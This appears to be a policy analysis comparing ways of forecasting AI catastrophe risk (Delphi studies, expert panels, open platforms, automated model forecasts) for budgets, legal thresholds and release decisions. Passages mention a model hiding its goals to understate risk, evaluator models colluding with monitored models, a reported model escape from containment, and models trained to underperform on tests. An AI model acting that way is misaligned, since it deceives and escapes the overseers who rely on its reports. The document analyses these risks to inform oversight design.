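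Deliberate deception would be harder to detect. A model that was hiding its goals would have a reason to understate the risk, and it could still forecast Tesla's deliveries well. The forecast would be least reliable in the situation it was meant to warn about. Comparing models from different developers and asking people the same questions would offer some protection. The institute describes automated forecasting as "a promising supplement to human elicitation".

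## Which format suits which policy decision

An official who asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030 can get answers from 0.3% to 21.5%. The MIT Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, one of its 24 risks. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 0.3% for AI as a whole, and the four language models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook had a median of 0.47%. Before choosing a format, the official needs to know how much of this 72-fold difference comes from the format and how much from differences in the questions asked.

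### Three figures for 2030

| | MIT Delphi | LEAP | Automated Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 21.5% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| What counts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind | More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years | At least a tenth of humanity dead |
| Assumed policy | No new measures against AI risks | None specified | None specified |
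| Summary figure | Mean of specialists | Median of experts | Median of four models |
| Date of answers | September–November 2025 | May–June 2026 | September 2026 |

A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so LEAP and the Outlook set a death threshold roughly 800 times as high as the MIT study's. Both also exclude catastrophes that kill nobody. Saeri and colleagues give their more lenient threshold as one reason their estimates are higher than those of forecasting tournaments.

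LEAP also asked its panel about smaller events. The median answers imply about a 16% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. That is about 50 times the panel's 0.3% for the larger catastrophe, so the definition of catastrophe could explain nearly all of the gap between LEAP and the MIT study.

That is an upper limit, because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. If LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the definition would account for a factor of 17, leaving a factor of about four for everything else, including the MIT panel's recruitment, its use of a mean and its assumption that governments take no new measures.

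The 16% is also rough. It is the product of two medians, a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens, so it may not match any expert's own estimate.

The financial threshold creates more uncertainty because its description doesn't match its dollar figure. The severity scale from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse" but starts it at $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who went by the description would give a much lower probability than one who went by the dollar figure.

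Under LEAP's forecasts, losses could easily reach that number. Interpolating between the median expert's forecasts for slow AI progress gives a total of about $170 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI from 2026 to 2030. An MIT panellist who expected these losses, added them up across the years and attributed 60% of them to AI would have classed the result as a catastrophe, even with slow AI progress.

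News reports can omit these details. The Axios (2026) story on the MIT study, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, opened by putting the odds of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities, or doing harm that "could kill millions", at one in five. Officials who quote any of the three figures should also state its event, deadline and assumed policy.

### What each format offers an official

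The table compares the formats on matters other than accuracy. "Workshop" means a small panel whose estimates feed a risk model.

| | Delphi | Workshop | Repeated panel | Open platform | Automated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months | Weeks to months | Several weeks | Immediate if the question is already open | Same day |
| Audit trail | Written reasons, dated rounds | A reason for each step of the model | Written reasons, dated surveys | Public history, often little reasoning | Stored reasons and sources |
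| Accountable people | Possible | Possible | Possible | Mostly pseudonyms | Only the operator |
| Easiest manipulation | Choosing the panel | Choosing the panel or the model's structure | Answering strategically | Adding accounts to a quiet question | Choosing the models or planting web pages |
| Secrecy | Possible | Easiest, with few people | Difficult with hundreds of people | Needs a closed site | Possible on a secure computer |
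| Main cost | Experts' time | Experts' and modellers' time | About $585,000 a year in fees for LEAP | Free to read | Computing and checking |
| Going out of date | Starts when the last round closes | Slower if the estimates are conditional | Depends on repeating questions | Depends on active forecasters | Weekly updates, but the models change |

Every format has weaknesses, and how much each one matters depends on the decision. A three-month wait for an estimate hardly affects a five-year budget, but it makes the estimate useless in an emergency.

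### Ranking risks for a budget

A finance ministry dividing money between reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war needs the same experts to judge all three risks on one scale, and it can wait several months for the answers. A Delphi study suits this decision because experts can explain to each other why they rank a risk high, and because its comparisons between risks are more reliable than its absolute figures.

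The ministry shouldn't rank by probability alone. Multiplying LEAP's 0.3% by 820 million deaths gives an expected loss of about 2.5 million lives. Multiplying the MIT panel's 21.5% by its threshold of a million gives 215,000, less than a tenth as many, even if every catastrophe reaches the threshold through deaths. The 215,000 is a minimum, since the 21.5% also covers events far above a million deaths, but nobody can calculate the true expected loss because the MIT panel's top category has no upper limit.

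Better categories would fix this. The organisers could ask for the chance of 1 million to 10 million deaths, then 10 million to 100 million, and so on, with financial losses on a separate scale. They could also ask how much an extra $1 billion of spending would reduce each risk, since spending on a large risk is a poor use of the budget if money can't reduce it.

Insurers could help estimate the cost of an event. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If every insurer prices the same scenario, their answers don't depend on what each imagines a catastrophe to be. Insurers are experienced at estimating damage but have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape human control, so the ministry would still need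 the probability from someone else.

### Setting a legal threshold

If a company challenges a legal limit in court, the regulator has to explain where the number came from, who supplied it and why it preferred their judgement to that of the company's experts. Speed matters less because writing the rule takes a year or more.

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk gave very different estimates for the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. A committee of specialists that examined the problem reported in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such work are procedural rather than technical. It set out four levels of study, with stricter procedures for more important or more disputed questions. At the stricter levels, a named team hears scientists argue for competing models, documents how it weighed them and takes responsibility for the result, while independent reviewers follow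 the work from the start. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to reassess their earthquake risk, and the owners used studies of this kind.

The commission has also used expert probabilities to propose a limit that inspectors can check by measuring a pipe's diameter. Its staff asked 12 experts how often coolant pipes of different sizes would break, to decide which breaks plants should have to handle under the strictest assumptions. To set the limit, the staff started from the pipe size that the estimates associated with one break in 100,000 years of reactor operation, then increased it to allow for uncertainty.

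An AI regulator could likewise use an expert panel to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require safeguards, and then write those capabilities into the rule. Companies would argue about test results, which is easier to settle than whether the risk is 0.9% or 1.1%. A panel on AI catastrophe would need a larger safety margin, though, because it would lack the kind of records that the pipe experts had of cracks and leaks.

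The European Commission describes its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) as a voluntary tool with which companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under this chapter, companies define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". They can gather information from expert panels and forecasts of general trends, among other methods.

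A company could comply with the code by asking its own panel, combining the answers however it liked and reporting the risk as "moderate". The code requires companies to justify and document their estimates, which gives regulators something to examine, but two companies with equally dangerous models could still report very different risks. The Commission could reduce these differences by publishing standard questions with fixed thresholds and deadlines.

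The code also requires companies to make a forecast that regulators could score. Companies must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company's safety framework must also set out forecasting methods. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies that signed the code discussed such forecasts at the third meeting of the Commission's taskforce.

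These forecast dates can be checked within a few years, unlike a forecast of catastrophe. If a company repeatedly reaches tiers a year before it said it would, the Commission has a good reason to require safeguards earlier. However, the company partly controls the outcome, because it can choose when to run the test that would show it has reached the next tier.

The MIT study would need more work before a regulator could rely on it in court. Most of its authors took part as experts, but their answers are anonymous, so a reader can't connect a probability to a person. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, but argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit any one panellist's influence. Anonymity protects experts from pressure, but it also prevents a company's lawyers from checking whether the people who gave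 the highest estimates worked for its competitors. A regulator could keep the names and answers in a sealed record that a judge can inspect.

### Approving a model against a deadline

Governments may increasingly have to decide whether a company can release a model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert gives a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

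An official who must decide within two weeks can't wait for a Delphi study with monthly rounds, or for LEAP, which takes several weeks from opening a survey to publishing the summary. An open forecasting platform can host the question, but its users know nothing about a model that the developer has shown only to the government.

A small standing panel could estimate an AI model's risk within a few days. In the Great Barrier Reef study, groups of five to nine people performed as well as a much larger group. The steps of the IDEA protocol can fit into a few days if the members have already agreed to take part and signed confidentiality agreements. Half the members could be specialists and half proven forecasters. If experts had already estimated the risk at each level of capability, as in the cyber risk models, the panel could start from those estimates and spend its time on what is unusual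 about the AI model being assessed.

The official also has to ask how much the release would add to the risk. Suppose the panel gives a 0.04% chance of a biological attack with a million deaths in the next year if the company doesn't release the model, 0.05% if it releases the model with safeguards, and 0.2% if it releases the model without them. The expected deaths are then 400, 500 and 2,000. Releasing the model with safeguards adds 100 expected deaths, and leaving out the safeguards adds another 1,500.

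Most published forecasts can't supply this difference, because their scenarios don't isolate the effect of a particular safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper launching the Outlook includes preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios, which are closer to what an official needs. However, language models have done poorly on conditional questions.

### Abaluck's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts before a model shows a dangerous ability. A government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models, called evaluators, which can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator forecasts the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if a company continues with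 its plans. If the probability exceeds a limit, the company has to pause. Human auditors then examine the company, and work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low enough for a fixed period.

Abaluck sets out what every question must specify and gives this example: if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, will an AI-assisted biological incident kill at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing factor? This is much more precise than the questions in the MIT study, and a regulator could use the same template for a human panel.

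The argument for inside access is strong because a company's researchers may know months before anyone else that a model has learned to do something dangerous, and public forecasts can't include that knowledge. The evaluators would run without an outside network connection and release only probabilities, with their explanations kept in sealed records for the regulator. Without these restrictions, a model made by Anthropic could leak OpenAI's code.

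Abaluck wrote in June 2026 that proven human forecasters still did better than the best models, and wanted occasional forecasts from superforecasters until the models caught up. The following month, a specialised AI system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. That removes part of the objection, but ForecastBench questions are about public events. Abaluck also wants proof that evaluators with inside information can beat outside forecasters at predicting things like release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and how well a model can persuade people to do something costly. One proposed test is for evaluators to predict how much the next model will speed up the training of a small neural network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made this training about 52 times as fast, compared with four times for a skilled human.

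Even if the evaluators pass these tests, the tripwire would be hard to check. Each forecast is conditional on the company continuing. When a forecast crosses the limit, the company stops, so nobody can find out whether that forecast was right. The regulator could score only the forecasts that stayed below the limit.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the regulator gets a weekly forecast for each of five companies, and random variation alone pushes each forecast over the limit in one week out of 100. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 93%. Requiring a forecast to exceed the limit two weeks in a row would cut that to about 2.5% if the variation is independent from week to week. This wouldn't help if the forecast rose because the regulator had replaced one evaluator with a more pessimistic one, since the new evaluator would be just as pessimistic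 the next week.

Abaluck suggests combining the risks by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the largest. Under that rule, with a limit of 2%, five independent risks of 1.5% each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one disaster is 7.3%. Asking directly for the chance of at least one of the listed disasters would avoid this problem.

Abaluck doesn't specify the limit and says only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. The Outlook put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. A useful limit would probably lie somewhere between these figures, but a regulator who chose 0.1% would rely on the evaluators to tell 0.05% from 0.2%, and no forecasting test has shown that they can.

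The evaluators could also collude with the models they watch. Abaluck would use models from several developers as evaluators, hide their identity from the companies and treat any communication between them as an alarm. The danger is more than theoretical, since Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Abaluck accepts that regulators probably can't entirely prevent models from hiding code, and would punish companies for deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges.

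For now, the evaluators would be more useful for deciding when to inspect a company than when to stop one. A needless inspection wastes a few weeks of auditors' time, so the regulator can accept many more false alarms. The company also keeps operating during the inspection, so at least some of the high forecasts would eventually resolve.

### Emergencies, and the platforms governments have tried

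In an emergency, officials usually act on something that has already happened, such as an attack or a model that escapes its test environment. A forecast can give them slightly earlier warning and help them judge whether the next few days will be worse.

Few current forecasts of catastrophe were available when the Hugging Face breach became public. The MIT answers were at least eight months old, LEAP had asked its catastrophe questions in May and June, and the automated Outlook didn't start until September. Metaculus questions were open, but a few new forecasters can shift their forecasts. Since September, the Outlook's operators have been able to rerun every question within a day of an incident. Officials would still do better to agree beforehand, with the help of an expert panel, which events would justify which powers, so that they could act on an event without waiting for a probability.

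Governments have sponsored continuous forecasting for warnings on other subjects. A centre at Georgetown University ran a platform called Foretell, which was succeeded in 2022 by INFER at the University of Maryland, with seed funding from the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy. RAND and the company Cultivate Labs took over INFER in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). Several thousand analysts, specialists and members of the public made forecasts on it. Subscribers received a monthly summary and an alert whenever a forecast moved notably, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative says happened once or twice a month. That is a manageable number for a busy official.

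Most of the evidence that officials used the forecasts comes from the people who ran the platform. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes the forecasts as a unique source of information for US government stakeholders, and RAND says they informed its own research and policy analysis. Neither statement identifies a decision that a forecast changed. The programme has since ended, and its website is a read-only archive.

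The closure shows a weakness of continuous forecasting. When a platform's funding ends, it stops producing forecasts, and a rule that depended on them would stop working too. A Delphi report remains available after its funding ends, although it slowly goes out of date.

*Modernizing Defense Through Crowdsourcing* lists the UK government's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, among active forecasting sites such as Metaculus. *The Economist* reported in April 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made forecasts on it in its first year. About 200 of them, or 15%, did so regularly, which is similar to the share of volunteers who stayed active in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. This participation suggests that civil servants found the platform interesting or useful, but it doesn't show whether ministers changed anything because of a forecast.

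US intelligence agencies have the longest record with crowd forecasting, and it is discouraging. They sponsored large forecasting projects between 2010 and 2020, including the tournament that produced the first superforecasters, but struggled to bring crowd forecasts into their reports systematically, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Collaborative Intelligence* urges the agencies to resume the work and to present it as a complement to traditional analysis. It attributes the earlier failures largely to internal politics. Analysts who judge what foreign governments will do have little reason to welcome a website that does the same thing and publishes a score.

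Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit enough forecasters. INFER's founders hoped to expand from a public site to classified government ones, where people with access to secret reports could forecast together. But a closed site has far fewer potential users. If 15% of them stay active, a department with 300 cleared analysts would get about 45 regular forecasters, spread over all its questions.

### Combining the formats

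A government can use both formats. It can hold a one-off elicitation to build a risk model and estimate the harm under different conditions, then use continuous forecasts to track how likely those conditions are. The elicitation provides named experts and written reasons, and the forecasts keep the risk estimate up to date.

The novice laboratory trials described earlier provide an example. Parry and colleagues' panel put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI's help in a future trial, and 1.3% if half did. Its overall estimate, after a trial in which AI gave no clear help, was 0.2%. That figure can approximate the risk if the next trial also finds no help, though it is slightly too high because it already allows for better AI later. The forecasts of the next trial's result are invented.

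| Result of the next trial | Risk of an outbreak | Forecast in January | Forecast after a strong new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear help from AI | 0.2% | 70% | 40% |
| A quarter of novices succeed | 0.7% | 20% | 35% |
| Half of novices succeed | 1.3% | 10% | 25% |
| Overall risk | | 0.41% | 0.65% |

The official sees the estimated risk rise by more than half without reconvening the biologists. The trial's result also resolves the forecasts in the last two columns within months, so the official can check how accurate the forecasters were.

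LEAP allows a partial test of whether such a calculation reproduces experts' direct estimates. Combining the panel's risks for slow and rapid progress with its 20% chance of rapid progress gave about 0.26% by 2030, 1.8% by 2050 and 3.6% by 2100. The experts' direct estimates were 0.3%, 2% and 5%. The larger gap for 2100 may arise because the calculation counts moderate progress as slow, or because it combines medians. The close match for the first two dates shows only that the experts' answers are consistent with each other.

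The panel's risk estimates are the weakest part of the design because nobody can score them. If the true risk is three times the panel's estimate in every row, the overall figure will be too low by a factor of three, however well the forecasters predict the trial. Frequent updates could also make officials trust the result too much, because a number that changes every week looks like a measurement.

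The conditions may also mean less than the panel assumed, as probably happened with the virology test. So when a condition comes true, the government should reconvene the panel within a few weeks and ask whether its estimate still holds. In the meantime, the government could take cheap precautions, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, and hold off on expensive ones.

Researchers haven't yet settled how to build AI risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading approaches and draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the field's open questions. A government that builds a combined system now should expect to replace parts of it.

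### When a rule depends on the number

All these formats have mostly produced numbers that nobody had much reason to distort. That would change if a public forecast could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

Open platforms would be the easiest to influence. On the Metaculus question about AI's share of catastrophes, recent forecasts are weighted so heavily that about 30 people coordinating their answers could set the median. AI company employees might enter low numbers, or people who want AI development to stop might enter high ones. Metaculus's scoring wouldn't deter them, because the question closes around 2100.

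Expert panels are harder to flood than continuous forecasts, but a few members can shift a panel's mean. Suppose 120 experts average 9% and the law requires action at 10%. If six experts who believe 9% answer 100% instead, the average rises to 13.6%. The median would hardly move, so a rule that uses a panel's estimate should use the median. A regulator should also choose the panel before the companies know which model it will judge, because otherwise each side will lobby over who gets a seat.

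Automated forecasts depend on what the forecasting models read, so companies could publish reassuring studies, and campaigners alarming ones, to influence the forecasts. Access to the companies' internal records makes this less effective, but it gives companies a reason to keep worrying results out of those records. Conditions based on benchmarks can also be manipulated, since a company can train a model to do badly on the relevant test.

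Keeping the number secret would prevent some of this, but then companies and the public couldn't challenge it. One compromise is to publish the questions, the method and the names of the panel in advance, keep the individual answers sealed, and release the estimates after the decision. Companies could still appeal, and the next panel could see how its predecessors had reasoned. If the law required the official to consider the forecast and explain any departure from it, but did not make it binding, people would also have much less reason to push a forecast from 9% to 11%.
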